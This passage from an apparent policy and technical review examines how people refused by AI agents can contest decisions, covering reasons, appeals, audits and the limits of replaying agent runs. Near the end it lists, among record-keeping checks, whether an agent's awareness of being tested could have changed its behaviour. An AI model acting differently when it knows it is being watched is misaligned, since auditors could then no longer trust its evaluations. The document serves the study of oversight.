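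This would remedy much of what went wrong in Houston, where neither the teachers nor the school district could check the scores. It would also help an investigator find the version of the system that made a past decision. But the woman is complaining about the decision on her own claim, which an audit of the system doesn't address. Suppose auditors find that the agent decides 97% of 100,000 claims correctly. That may be better than human officials manage, but 3,000 people have still received wrong decisions, and the presumption in the agency's favour gives them no way to find out.

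The dossier is best understood as an addition to individual reasons, and Caputo describes it as an addendum to the traditional record. He suggests that agencies check AI-written explanations by requiring the explanations to cite specific evidence, comparing the citations with the record, and testing whether the factors they give fit the system's behaviour in similar cases. Reruns would be useful for that last check, once the agency has committed to a reason.

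### Officials rationalise too

A defender of AI agents can reply that the reasons people give are no more trustworthy. Caputo cites psychological research showing that people often can't report what influenced their judgements. An examiner who refuses a disability claim may sincerely give a reason that played no part in her decision, and no court can observe her thinking to check.

This is true, but the duty to give reasons never depended on access to anyone's thoughts. The *Overton Park* court discouraged inquiries into officials' mental processes where the agency had made findings when it made its decision. A stated ground is useful because it commits the agency. A court can compare it with the statute and the evidence, and the next claimant can demand the same treatment. These benefits remain even if the official had a different motive, such as impatience.

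The objection does reveal a weakness in relying on timing. When an official has to write reasons before she knows whether anyone will sue, the effort may make her notice that she can't justify the decision. An agent can write a fluent paragraph for any result in seconds, at the moment of decision, so its reasons would pass the timing test in *Chenery* even if they had nothing to do with the result. Courts will need other evidence that model-written reasons are the actual basis for a decision. They may be able to get it more easily than they can for human officials, because an agent can be rerun with one fact changed, which is impossible with a disability examiner.

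### Delay, and who can afford to sue

Three of the seven justices who took part in *Chenery* dissented. Justice Hugo Black wrote for them that the Commission's grounds were clear enough, and that demands for detailed findings could bog agencies down in "a quagmire of minutiae". Later experience partly supports him. Caputo describes a recent revision of the American limit on fine particles in the air. Changing one number took three years, and the agency had to process 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page introduction to the rule. He argues that agencies write such documents to survive lawsuits, and that this favours those who can afford to threaten litigation over an air pollution rule, such as a construction company, over those who can't, such as the children with asthma who breathe the air.

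The objection is strongest against general rules, which attract organised and well-funded opponents, and weaker for individual decisions. The reasons the woman needs would fit on one page, and *South Bucks* requires no more than that. Without them she would have to go to court just to find out why she lost, which is harder for her than for a company with in-house lawyers.

Caputo admits that his proposal could become another layer of paperwork. He doesn't expect this, because auditors can reuse an evaluation across many decisions, so oversight should cost less per decision as systems grow. He says the proposal fails if the cost of audits rises in step with the complexity of the models. There is little evidence yet either way.

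### Where the duty stops

None of this helps the woman whose loan application the bank refused. The American statute behind *Overton Park* and *State Farm* applies to federal agencies. Article 41 of the Charter covers the EU's own institutions, although national authorities owe similar duties under other rules. English courts review some private bodies that exercise public functions, but a bank deciding whether to lend isn't one of them. An employer, insurer or landlord that uses an agent can usually refuse someone without giving the kind of reasons these cases require.

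Legislatures have extended parts of the duty to particular private decisions. American lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit, and Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation. The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to the duty on public bodies. When an online platform removes a post or suspends an account, Article 17 requires it to state the facts it relied on, whether it used automated means, the legal or contractual ground, and why the content falls under that ground. It must also tell the user how to seek redress. If an agent suspends someone's account, that person may therefore have a right to fuller reasons than someone an agent rejects for a job.

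## The case for appeals and outside checks in place of explanations

Even a full explanation does little for someone if nobody who can change the decision considers her reply. Suppose the benefits agency tells the woman that it refused her claim because she can walk 200 metres. She writes back that she can do it only in agony, but a clerk files the letter and nobody reconsiders her claim.

Some lawyers and designers conclude that a person affected by an AI agent's decision first needs a procedure with notice of the decision, a hearing, a reviewer who can change the result, and a deadline. Other critics of explanation would rely mainly on independent testing of the whole system, because they think explaining decisions to individuals costs too much or helps too little.

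### A hearing officer who trusts the computer

American due process law requires government agencies to notify people and hear their side before taking away something important, such as a benefit. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) argued that automation was undermining both protections. Computer systems were ending people's food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, often without any official involved. The systems in Colorado and Texas kept no audit trail of the facts and rules behind each step, so people who got a hearing had little information they could use to challenge the decision.

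Programmers had also changed the rules while turning them into code. Colorado's software asked food stamp applicants whether they were beggars, and a programming error seems to have imposed illegal income limits on Medicaid patients with breast cancer.

A hearing might not catch such errors, because hearing officers tend to presume that a computer's decision is right. Citron proposes that agencies warn officers about this tendency and require them to state how much they relied on the system. Matching reruns could make the problem worse, because an officer who sees ten identical refusals may treat them as ten separate opinions, although all ten came from the same rule and file.

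An expert witness could explain the software's mistakes, but experts are expensive. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), American courts decide how much procedure a person is due by weighing her interest and the errors an extra safeguard would probably prevent against the cost to the government. Citron objects that the test compares the high fixed cost of examining a system with the benefit in a single case. Suppose an expert charges $40,000 to find out why the software ended a child's Medicaid, and the coverage is worth $5,000 a year. The expense looks excessive for that child alone. But if the expert finds a coding error that has cut off 2,000 other children, the $40,000 protects coverage worth about $10 million a year.

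The judge has to decide before anyone knows what the expert will find. But even a 1% chance of finding an error that large would be worth about $100,000, more than twice the expert's fee. Citron's reform therefore makes the most sense for systems that decide many similar cases, such as benefits agents.

### What a right to contest should contain

Due process binds governments, so it does not help someone whose bank refuses them a loan. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, that would also cover private decisions. They want this right to supplement regulation of whole systems, the focus of most earlier American proposals.

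Kaminski and Urban classify contest procedures by two choices lawmakers make. The first is whether the law fixes the steps of a challenge in advance or sets a general standard and leaves others to decide later what counts as adequate. The second is whether the law covers only procedure or also defines what the person is entitled to if she is right. Together, these choices give four types of procedure.

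Their case studies include American credit card disputes, which follow unusually precise rules. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and settle the matter within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most, and it can't collect the disputed amount in the meantime. The law also lists what counts as a billing error. By contrast, Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right to contest a decision without specifying who must hear the challenge or what they must consider.

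A cardholder can win a dispute over a charge without learning anything about the software that approved it. This is the best evidence that a good procedure can work without an explanation. But the cardholder already knows whether she bought the item. A refused loan applicant would have to guess at grounds for an appeal unless the procedure also let her see her file.

Copyright law has a similar procedure for online platforms. If a platform removes a user's video after a copyright complaint, the user can send a counter-notice, and the platform normally restores the video within 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues. The deadline makes the platform act even if it would rather not look at the case again.

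### Building the appeal into the system

Designers can prepare for challenges to a system's decisions before it makes any. Diakopoulos cites work by Alfrink and colleagues (2022), who want AI systems to be "open and responsive to human intervention throughout their lifecycle", including during design. Helpful features include human review, adequate documentation, and ways for people to find others whom the system has treated similarly. Designers can also involve the people affected early enough to remove some causes of dispute. A disabled claimant who tried out the benefits agent before launch might have pointed out that the form asks how far people can walk but not how much pain walking causes them.

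Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* recommends that people have the right to show a reviewer relevant facts that the automated process did not consider. If the law makes a benefit depend on medical necessity, for example, people should be able to prove it with evidence beyond the factors in the software. The woman could then tell the reviewer about her pain, even though the agent's form had no place for it. Freiesleben and colleagues identified the same need in the case of the student with dated drafts, but here the procedure guarantees that someone will consider the evidence.

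According to research by Veluwenkamp and Buijsman that Diakopoulos describes, the reviewer needs access to the reasons that are supposed to justify the result and the authority to act on them. An appeals procedure therefore still depends on reasons, though the reviewer may need them more than the claimant does. A reviewer who sees only the refusal and a set of matching reruns could make a new decision on the claim, but could not tell what had gone wrong the first time.

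### Testing the system instead of explaining the decision

Kate Vredenburgh defends explanation on moral grounds in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). Banks, employers and public agencies have great power over people, who need to be able to represent their own interests when dealing with these institutions. Vredenburgh calls this informed self-advocacy. Someone who understands how an institution decides can plan around its rules, recognise a mistake and hold somebody responsible for it.

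In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Elanor Taylor doubts that automated systems can provide explanations that serve these purposes, and she recommends judging the systems by their outcomes instead. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg go further in *No Right to an Explanation*. They distinguish several versions of the right and argue that the most popular ones are superfluous, impossible to satisfy or based on the wrong moral grounds.

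The case for testing is clearest for discrimination. Suppose an auditor sends a bank's agent 10,000 invented applications in pairs that differ only in the applicant's postcode, and the agent approves 62% of those from one district and 48% of those from another. No refused applicant could discover this from her own letter, even if everything in it were true. The auditor doesn't have to wait for complaints or trust the agent's account of its own reasons. Edwards and Veale similarly warned that individual rights favour people with the time and money to use them.

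Citron proposed something similar for benefits software. Independent policy experts would write hypothetical cases, including unusual ones, and record the correct result for each. The agency would run the software on all of them before launch, during its introduction and after every policy change. For an AI agent, testers would have to run each case several times. Such a test compares the result with an answer worked out independently, which a rerun of the woman's claim does not do.

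Defenders of explanation reply that testing gives the person affected no role. She can't tell the auditors what they have overlooked, and their report won't settle her own claim. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, adds that accurate systems can still lack legitimacy. He calls a power legitimate when the people subject to it widely believe that it is exercised rightfully. He thinks even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy without the recognisable rules, understandable reasons and credible second look that people want.

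If Abiri is right, people will resist systems that rely on audits alone, but people's beliefs about an institution don't determine what it owes them. Vredenburgh's argument addresses what institutions owe people, and it is hard to rebut when it comes to mistakes in one person's file, which an audit of invented applications can't find. The critics are more persuasive about patterns across many cases.

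Where a detailed explanation of every result isn't feasible, Abiri would have institutions publish stable principles for the system, send short letters stating their reasons when the consequences are serious, and give people a predictable way to contest the outcome.

### Arkansas and Idaho

Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) argue that individual challenges can uncover errors in a whole system. This happened in Arkansas after the state began using an algorithm to set home care hours for disabled people on Medicaid. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) report in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* that nearly half of the recipients had their hours cut substantially. Officials defended the algorithm as "much more objective" than human assessors and pointed out that some people had gained hours.

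Recipients sued. The Verge reported in 2018 that the litigation had revealed coding errors: the software didn't properly account for diabetes and handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which reduced the hours of hundreds of people. In another case, an assessor had recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. Testing the code would not have found that mistake, because the code was given a misleading answer.

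The claimants made progress in court on procedural grounds before anyone had settled what was wrong with the algorithm. According to Bellovin's *Contestability*, the Arkansas Supreme Court in *Ledgerwood* (2017) faulted the state for adopting the new method without proper notice. The court also rejected the state's argument that recipients had to exhaust its internal appeals before suing. The state granted back pay and made exceptions for individual plaintiffs, but resisted audits and changes to the system. It abandoned the algorithm after further lawsuits and public protest.

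The exceptions show the risk of relying on appeals alone, since an agency can settle with the few who complain and keep using a faulty system on everyone else. But the Arkansas case is also evidence against relying only on testing, because the state resisted outside scrutiny and recipients had to sue to expose the errors.

In Idaho, a formula cut people's Medicaid budgets, and the state would not let them examine it because it called the formula a trade secret. They argued, much as the Houston teachers did, that the state had denied them a meaningful opportunity to contest the cuts. In 2017 they secured an agreement to replace the system, but the state had not fully carried it out by 2026, about fourteen years after the dispute began. A deadline for answering each claimant would not have solved this, because the claimants also needed somebody with the power to enforce a change to the whole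 system.

Pi and colleagues studied 43 challenges to AI, mostly well-publicized ones. Institutions moved faster when the harm was obvious and they had an easy alternative. The British government withdrew an algorithm for grading school-leaving exams in 2020, the year students protested against it, because teachers' assessments could replace it. Well-known disputes can show how institutions resist, but we can't use them to estimate what share of ordinary appeals succeed, because the sample leaves out people who gave up after the first letter.

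### Whether human reviewers correct mistakes

Laws increasingly promise human review, and Colorado's will do so for some automated decisions from 2027. Such review does little good if reviewers approve whatever the computer produced. Citron, writing with Ryan Calo in *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), again doubted that judicial review could do much while people were so strongly inclined to trust automated results.

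Studies of judges are more mixed. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in criminal justice, concludes that AI advice has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges evidently don't just copy the recommendations. But a judge who departs from the advice may be correcting an error or introducing one, and the review finds large gaps in the research on how judges respond.

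Explanations may not make people more independent of the AI either. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which 48 people made parole decisions. They agreed with the AI 58.85% of the time when it gave no explanation of its fairness, and 56.61% of the time when it did, a difference small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.305). The explanations may have helped in other ways, as the title suggests.

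These studies concern people who receive AI advice while making a first decision. Reviewing an appeal is different because the claimant may bring new evidence and the reviewer knows that somebody objects. Reversing a decision can also be harder than making one, since it may mean admitting that a colleague or an expensive system was wrong.

Direct evidence about the people affected is scarce. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of what happened to individuals whose cases went through an AI-assisted process in the British justice system. In evaluations, operators mostly reported how satisfied they were and how much time they had saved.

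Knowing the share of decisions that reviewers overturn would not fill this gap. Suppose 1,000 people appeal and 200 of the original decisions were wrong. A reviewer who corrects 100 of the wrong decisions and leaves every correct one alone has an overturn rate of 10%. A reviewer who overturns 100 decisions at random has the same rate, but corrects only about 20 errors and reverses about 80 correct decisions. To tell the two reviewers apart, researchers need an independent judgment of which decisions were wrong.

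Institutions may also use the human reviewer as an excuse. Pi and colleagues describe how the insurer UnitedHealth, when sued over denied medical coverage, emphasised that its algorithm only advised human decision-makers. They connect such arguments with what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the "moral crumple zone", where a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failures. A reviewer with ten minutes per case and no authority to reverse the result is in much the same position.

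### An explanation that put people off appealing

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin tested how explanations affect people who have lost a case. They asked 859 British adults to imagine an unfavourable court decision made with AI assistance, according to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026). One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation. Participants then rated their trust and intention to appeal on seven-point scales.

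| | No explanation | How the AI worked | How it reached the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 | 4.33 |

Confidence in the reliability of the process rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The researchers attribute most of this to procedural justice, the feeling that a process is fair. Respect, its most important part, accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust.

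Participants who learned only how the AI worked received no grounds for the ruling against them, yet their intention to appeal fell by 0.80 points. It fell by 0.93 points, only slightly more, among those who learned how the AI had reached its recommendation. So people probably did not become less inclined to appeal mainly because they had examined the grounds and found them sound. A general description of the AI may have been enough to reassure them.

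Whether that is good depends on whether the decision was right. An explanation that persuades someone to drop a hopeless appeal saves her time and money, but the same explanation would harm someone with a strong case if it persuaded her to accept a mistaken ruling. An institution that wants fewer appeals could exploit the effect without improving its decisions, for instance by sending every refused applicant a warm letter about how carefully it tests its software.

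Imagined rulings may provoke weaker reactions than real ones, and people who intend to appeal may not do so. But *The Importance of Perceived Procedural Justice Among Defendants With a Non-Western Background* reports a similar pattern in real Dutch criminal cases, where defendants who felt more fairly treated were less inclined to protest against the outcome (a standardised coefficient of −0.45). The defendants were not randomly assigned to fair or unfair treatment, so other differences between them may explain part of the link.

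A hearing can have a similar effect. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports experiments in which people thought proceedings before an AI judge were less fair than those before a human judge. A hearing and more interpretable decisions narrowed the gap. The procedural view therefore has the same weakness as explanation, since an empty hearing might also reassure people who ought to keep contesting the decision.

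### Evidence that could decide between appeals and testing

A fair comparison would count how many wrong decisions each approach corrects. For appeals, the share is

a × r

where a is the proportion of wrongly refused people who appeal and r is the proportion of those appeals that succeed. Explanations may push the two in opposite directions. Suppose 40% of wrongly refused people appeal without an explanation and half of them succeed, so that appeals correct 20% of the errors. If an explanation lowers the first figure to 30% but helps people argue well enough to raise the second to 70%, appeals correct 21%. The Dublin experiment provides some evidence about a but none about r.

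How many errors outside testing corrects depends on how many share a cause that auditors can find, and on whether the agency reopens every affected case. Testing could correct far more errors than appeals, including errors affecting people who never complained, if most wrong refusals resemble the miscoded cerebral palsy in Arkansas. But if most resemble the amputee's record, each with its own cause, auditors would miss them and only the person affected would be likely to notice.

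A benefits agency could find out with a trial. An independent panel would first interview a random sample of refused claimants and decide their claims afresh, without telling the agency the results. The agency would offer all of them an appeal but send an explanation to only half, chosen at random, while a separate team of auditors tested the system. After a set period, the researchers would compare the corrections with the panel's decisions, and the agency would correct any remaining errors. The researchers should also record which claimants appealed, since correcting errors only for people with lawyers would confirm Edwards and Veale's fears.

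## Can an agent's action be replayed, and what does a match prove?

A conventional credit model computes the same score from the same file every time, but an agent that refused a loan application may reach a different decision when the bank reruns it unchanged, for reasons unrelated to the applicant. What a match or mismatch proves depends on what could have varied between the runs.

### Why reruns differ

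Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the model, given the woman's file, assigns "refuse" a probability of 70% and "refer to a loan officer" 30%. About three runs in ten would then refer her. At a temperature of zero the software always takes the most probable token, so every run would refuse her. A fixed seed makes the software repeat the same random draws.

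Neither setting guarantees a repeat, because the probabilities themselves can shift slightly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1,010. A model does a huge number of additions to produce each token. When "refuse" and "refer" are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the agent may then call different tools.

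Engineers commonly blamed this on processors that work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified a different main cause in a post on the company's blog, *Connectionism*. A server processes many customers' requests in batches, and the size of a batch affects how the server divides up the sums. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the arithmetic for a request can be perfectly repeatable within a given batch and still differ from one batch to another. The woman's application may therefore get slightly different arithmetic on a busy morning than at midnight. Changing the hardware would not help, since the post, quoted in Willison (2025), reports the same problem on servers without graphics processors.

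Horace He and colleagues rewrote the arithmetic so that its operations run in the same order whatever the batch size. A summary on OpenAI's developer forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different completions before the change and one afterwards. The first version cut the server's output per second by about 61.5%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). The loss fell to about 34% after SGLang's developers built the method into their program for serving models, as they describe in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

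One customer's need for repeatability can also slow down other customers' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request requiring it cut the output of the whole batch by 56%, and suggests that this may be why engineers use repeatable computation mostly for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) tries to reduce the slowdown by padding batches to a standard shape, so that ordinary fast arithmetic gives the same results each time. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the server's scheduler and its memory of earlier text must also behave consistently, because they determine what goes into the calculation.

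A bank that runs its own model could accept this trade-off for loan decisions, but it would have to do so from the start. If it switches to repeatable arithmetic only after the woman complains, it will get the same answer on every replay, but that answer may differ from the one it gave her. The original answer could have depended on which other requests shared her batch, and nobody recorded them.

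An agent's tools add another source of variation because they may return different information on the second run. If the woman pays off a car loan between the two runs, the credit bureau returns a different file. The bank may also have revised its lending policy, or a search may return its results in a new order. The agent could then reach a different decision even if it behaves exactly as before.

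Finally, the company that supplies the model may replace it. Han gave 32 invented financial cases to four successive releases of Claude Opus spanning 185 days, three times each, with the instructions unchanged. The second release gave the same most common verdict as the first in every case, but the third and fourth each did so in only 29 of the 32 (0.906). Every changed verdict was more cautious, for example "hold" instead of "buy". The later verdicts may well have been better, but a bank could no longer reproduce the earlier ones. The third and fourth releases also changed the verdict in different cases, so a bank could not tell from the overall figure which past decisions to check.

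A supplier can also withdraw the controls that a replay needs, as Anthropic did when Claude Opus 5 stopped accepting a temperature setting. Even the tightest available controls don't guarantee a repeat on a supplier's servers. Han pinned a smaller Claude model to a dated release at temperature zero, and one of 320 runs still deviated. With Opus 5 on its default settings, one of 960 runs changed a clear credit approval to a referral, citing a single late payment. Han treats both deviations as counterexamples, since one deviation can't establish a rate. The second is still troubling for an applicant because the reason given for the referral sounded reasonable.

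### What a replay runs again

Most of these causes disappear in a frozen replay, because the software reads the old answers instead of asking for new ones. The modes in NovaFabric, the recording system that Seyedkazemi Ardebili developed, differ in how much they run again. As of its October 2026 release they work as follows:

| Mode | What runs | Where answers come from |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic | Nothing; a person inspects the record | The record |
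| Semantic | Nothing; software scores the recorded responses by text similarity | The record |
| Exact | Nothing; software reports whether the run qualifies for exact repetition | The record |
| Mocked | The agent's program | Stored model responses and supported tool results |
| Intervention (experimental) | The agent's program, if the record includes a command to run | Stored responses, some of which the investigator replaces |

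The names of the replay modes can mislead. In this release, the exact mode checks only whether the record fixes the software environment and includes a seed for every model call, but someone who hears that a bank performed an "exact replay" might reasonably assume that the bank had run the model on the application again. The exact and semantic modes did call a live model in the earlier release described in Seyedkazemi Ardebili's September paper. The October report explains that suppliers change their models, so running a prompt again next month is "a new experiment, not a reproduction".

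A match in mocked mode is therefore evidence about the program around the model. If the program receives the same responses and takes the same steps, the bank knows that its own code still behaves as it did. This check is useful after a software update, since a different result would point to the update as the cause. But the bank can't use it to tell whether the model would refuse the woman again.

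*Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems* (Mudasiru, 2026) presents a tool that records everything an agent exchanges with the outside world and later replays it with no network access. All 250 replays of five workloads were faithful, and the median time per step fell by 98.3%. Both results are what one would hope for from a system that looks up answers instead of generating them. They show that the tool captured enough to rerun those workloads, which many recorders fail to do.

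In Seyedkazemi Ardebili's own tests, the recorder NovaFabric rejected records after all three kinds of tampering tested: changing a field, removing the seal and altering the timestamp. But an early version had failed to record network calls, file changes and human approvals even though capture appeared to have succeeded, so a seal would have protected an incomplete record. After the repair, records contained on average 65% of the kinds of evidence that each test scenario called for. Much of the rest was evidence the system could not yet capture.

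The replay reports were also wrong about where tool results came from. They listed the results as stored when the program was contacting live tools. These live calls explained why most of the replayed workloads had failed to finish, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili confirmed the fault with a replay that tried to connect to a real machine even though the record held the answer. The October version can supply stored results for many tools, but nobody has repeated the original evaluation on it.

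### When the record has no answer

A frozen replay works as long as the agent requests the same information as it did the first time. An investigator who wants to know why the bank refused the woman has to change something, and the agent may then need information it didn't request before.

Suppose the agent read that the applicant earned €2,000 a month, looked up the lending rules for incomes below €2,500, and refused her. In the replay, the investigator changes her income to €3,000. The agent now requests the rules for higher incomes, which the record doesn't contain. The investigator has to decide beforehand how the replay will handle such a request.

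NovaFabric's mocked mode stops by default. It reports a divergence if the agent makes a request with no stored answer or leaves a stored answer unused. Stopping is the safest choice, and it shows that income affected what the agent looked up, but not whether the agent would have approved her.

The investigator could instead let the agent call the live tool. The tool would return today's lending rules, so both the applicant's income and the rules might differ from the original run, and either could explain a changed decision. A live call may also do something irreversible, such as sending the applicant a second refusal letter. NovaFabric sorts tools by the changes they can make and requires the operator's permission before running the riskier ones.

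A made-up reply, such as "no rules found", avoids the side effects, but the agent might then refuse her for lack of rules. The best solution is to preserve the sources as well as the answers. If the bank keeps a dated copy of its whole rulebook, the tool can answer the new request as it would have on the day of the refusal. Khatchadourian similarly recommends freezing the environment and resetting it between runs if the agent can alter it. The bank can do this for its own rulebook, but probably not for a credit bureau's database.

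*Repair or Resample* (2026) combines stored and live answers. The software restarts the agent and feeds it the recorded answers up to the step the investigator wants to change, checking that each request matches the record. It then makes the change and lets the agent continue live. The replay is guaranteed to match the original run only up to the change, and only if the investigator has restored or isolated anything outside the agent that affects it. What happens after that can vary from run to run, so the investigator needs several continuations with the change and several without it.

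An investigator can't yet use NovaFabric's experimental intervention mode to learn how the loan agent would have responded to an altered credit file. The mode can replace a stored model response and pass the replacement to the running program, but a replaced tool result appears only in the new record, so the agent never receives the altered file.

### The same decision by different steps

Two live runs can agree on the decision but not on how the agent reached it. Khatchadourian analysed 2,957 recorded runs of seven models on two invented financial tasks, triaging alerts about suspicious transactions and repairing faulty data. A model counted as repeating itself on a case only if all its runs agreed. These are some of the results:

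| Model and task | Cases with the same decision in every run | Cases with the same tools in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, data repair | 84% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, alerts | 82% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, alerts | 86% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, alerts | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3.3, alerts | 100% | 100% |

Sonnet repeated its decisions far more often than its steps. On the alerts, GPT-OSS repeated its steps more often than its decisions, and in three cases it called the same tools in the same order every time but reached different decisions. So matching steps don't prove that the decisions match, and matching decisions don't prove that the steps do. Granite's perfect score is the least impressive because it never called a tool, so its matching sequences were all empty.

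A change in the sequence of tool calls may be harmless. On the alerts, Sonnet used the same set of tools in every run of every case and varied only the order or number of calls. On data repair, the set stayed the same in only 56% of cases, so the agent sometimes consulted a source in one run that it skipped in another. Skipping a source matters much more to a loan applicant if it was the only check on her income than if it was a second look at the policy.

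Some of the matching decisions may have been software defaults rather than the model's answers. When the software could not find a permitted answer in the model's output, it filled in "investigate" for alerts and "quarantine" for data repair. The logs don't distinguish these defaults from real answers, so although all three runs on the negative trade price ended in "quarantine", we can't tell whether the model chose it. A bank whose software recorded "refuse" whenever it couldn't interpret the model's output could get ten matching refusals in the same way.

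The number of runs also affects the result. Suppose an agent gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, independently each time. The chance that k runs all agree is

0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ

which is 73% for three runs but only about 43% for eight. The agent is equally unstable in both tests, but eight runs give it more chances to show it. Khatchadourian ran the models hosted by outside companies three times per case and the local models eight times, so the percentages in the table are not a fair ranking. The three-run scores for Sonnet would probably be lower with eight runs.

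By the same arithmetic, the bank's ten refusals are decent evidence that the agent would usually refuse the woman, but weak evidence that it could not have approved her. If the agent approved her in one run out of ten on average, ten reruns would all end in refusal about 35% of the time. Even with a one-in-four chance of approval on each run, this would happen about 6% of the time. The bank would need 29 refusals in a row before a 10% chance of approval became an unlikely explanation by the common 5% standard.

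### Authority and evidence

Han derives a rule for banks from problems like these: an institution should not give an agent more authority than it can later account for with the evidence it keeps. An agent that summarises credit files for a loan officer needs only a modest record, because the officer makes the decision. If the bank lets the same agent refuse people, it has to keep enough to explain and reconstruct each refusal. Han calls the shortfall the verifiability gap and writes it as

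G = max(0, ρ(A) − V)

where A is the authority the agent exercised, ρ(A) is the verification which that authority requires, and V is the verification that the retained evidence allows. The standard that the evidence has to meet affects both ρ(A) and V, and V also depends on who is checking and how long after the decision.

A version of the formula measures the gap in bits. If a refusal could have come about in eight equally likely ways that an auditor needs to tell apart, the record must contain at least three bits, because it takes three yes-or-no answers to distinguish eight possibilities. As Han admits, three bits about something irrelevant would satisfy the formula without helping the auditor. None of the experiments calculates the gap for an actual decision, so for now the formula is only a principle for deciding what to delegate.

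A bank can close the gap by requiring a person to approve refusals, by keeping fuller records of what the agent read and did, or by preserving the exact model, data and settings. A bank often can't preserve a model that another company owns. In that case, Han argues, it should delegate less or run its own model. It should also reconsider the agent's authority after every significant change to the model, how the agents are arranged or the evidence it keeps, instead of waiting for an annual review.

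The experiment with the refitted credit model shows why a calendar is a poor guide. The two versions ranked applicants by risk almost equally well, scoring 0.7901 and 0.7899 on a standard measure where 1 is perfect. But they disagreed on 23 of 1,937 applicants, including case 2270, which changed from a denial to a referral. Under the old version, all 23 had scored within 0.0161 of a threshold. The bank's overall statistics would not have revealed the change. Because this model had no randomness, tools or outside supplier, preserving the old version was enough to recover every past decision.

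Another experiment varied how many agents worked on a case. In the larger arrangements, agents passed reports down a chain, and only the last one gave a verdict. With the temperature at zero, a single agent and a team of ten each repeated all their verdicts when rerun, but they agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases. Both used the same model and written policy, so switching from one arrangement to the other would have changed the bank's decision in half the cases. Testing either arrangement for repeatability would not have revealed this.

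Repeatability can even improve as a system gets worse at telling cases apart. Han measures this by how evenly the verdicts are spread:

D = H / log n

Here n is the number of possible verdicts and H is the entropy of the verdicts given, a measure of how varied they are. D is 0 if every case gets the same verdict and 1 if the verdicts are evenly divided. On the invented cases, agreement between runs rose from 0.750 with five agents to 0.875 with forty, but D fell from 0.336 to 0.086. With forty agents, the system escalated all eight of its money-laundering alerts.

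The last experiment used 32 real credit applications, of which the older credit model had denied 12, referred 10 and approved 10. The small language model that repeated its records byte for byte approved all 32, so D was zero. With fifty agents and no temperature setting, the same model denied 30 of the 32, while a somewhat larger model referred 30, which gives D = 0.213 in both cases. The older model's decisions don't show who would have repaid, so the experiment can't show how many of the language models' decisions were wrong. But at most one of these three sets of decisions can be nearly all correct, because they give most of the same applicants different outcomes.

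Han states several limits. Most of the experiments used only 32 cases, enough to show that these failures can happen but not how common they are in banking. The tests with many agents mainly used small models with three or eight billion parameters, because the leading commercial model rejected the necessary settings. A commercial model tested in three arrangements showed a similar loss of variety, though it repeated its verdicts more reliably. Adding agents lengthened the text and increased the number of calls, so the tests can't isolate the effect of passing reports down a chain. The study measured only reproducibility, although the theory also concerns explanation.

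The theory's claims about whole industries remain untested too. Han studied filings from the six US states with the most mortgage applications and found that two systems handled 78% to 90% of automated mortgage decisions each year from 2019 to 2023. If either system changed and its old version wasn't kept, many lenders at once might be unable to reproduce past decisions. The filings show that lenders depend on these two systems, but not whether such a loss has happened.

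### Checking the record before anyone complains

A bank could find out whether its records would support a replay before it has to rely on one. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, proposes scoring them. The method was designed for safety tests of agents, where two tests can report the same success rate although one kept a full record and the other little more than a mark for success. It asks how well the record allows someone to recover eight things:

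- what the agent did,
- what it had permission to do,
- what any monitoring system could see,
- which policy was in force,
- who was responsible,
- whether a replay with changed conditions is possible,
- whether the evidence is sufficient for the claim someone wants to make, and
- whether the agent's awareness of being tested could have affected its behaviour.

The first version of the software checks twelve fields. Scores on four sets of records that looked alike ranged from 0.458 to 0.833, and none of the records met the conditions for a replay with something changed. The sample is tiny and Solozobov ran no new models, so the results are weak evidence about agents in general. The method's ability to return "insufficient evidence" is more valuable than the scores. A bank that got this result for its loan agent would know that it could not properly investigate a complaint. Under Han's rule,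 it should then stop letting the agent refuse applicants until it had fixed the records.

### What a match proves, and what a mismatch proves

A matching replay supports a claim only if the replay would probably not have matched had the claim been false. We can use this test to sort the claims a bank might make about its ten refusals.

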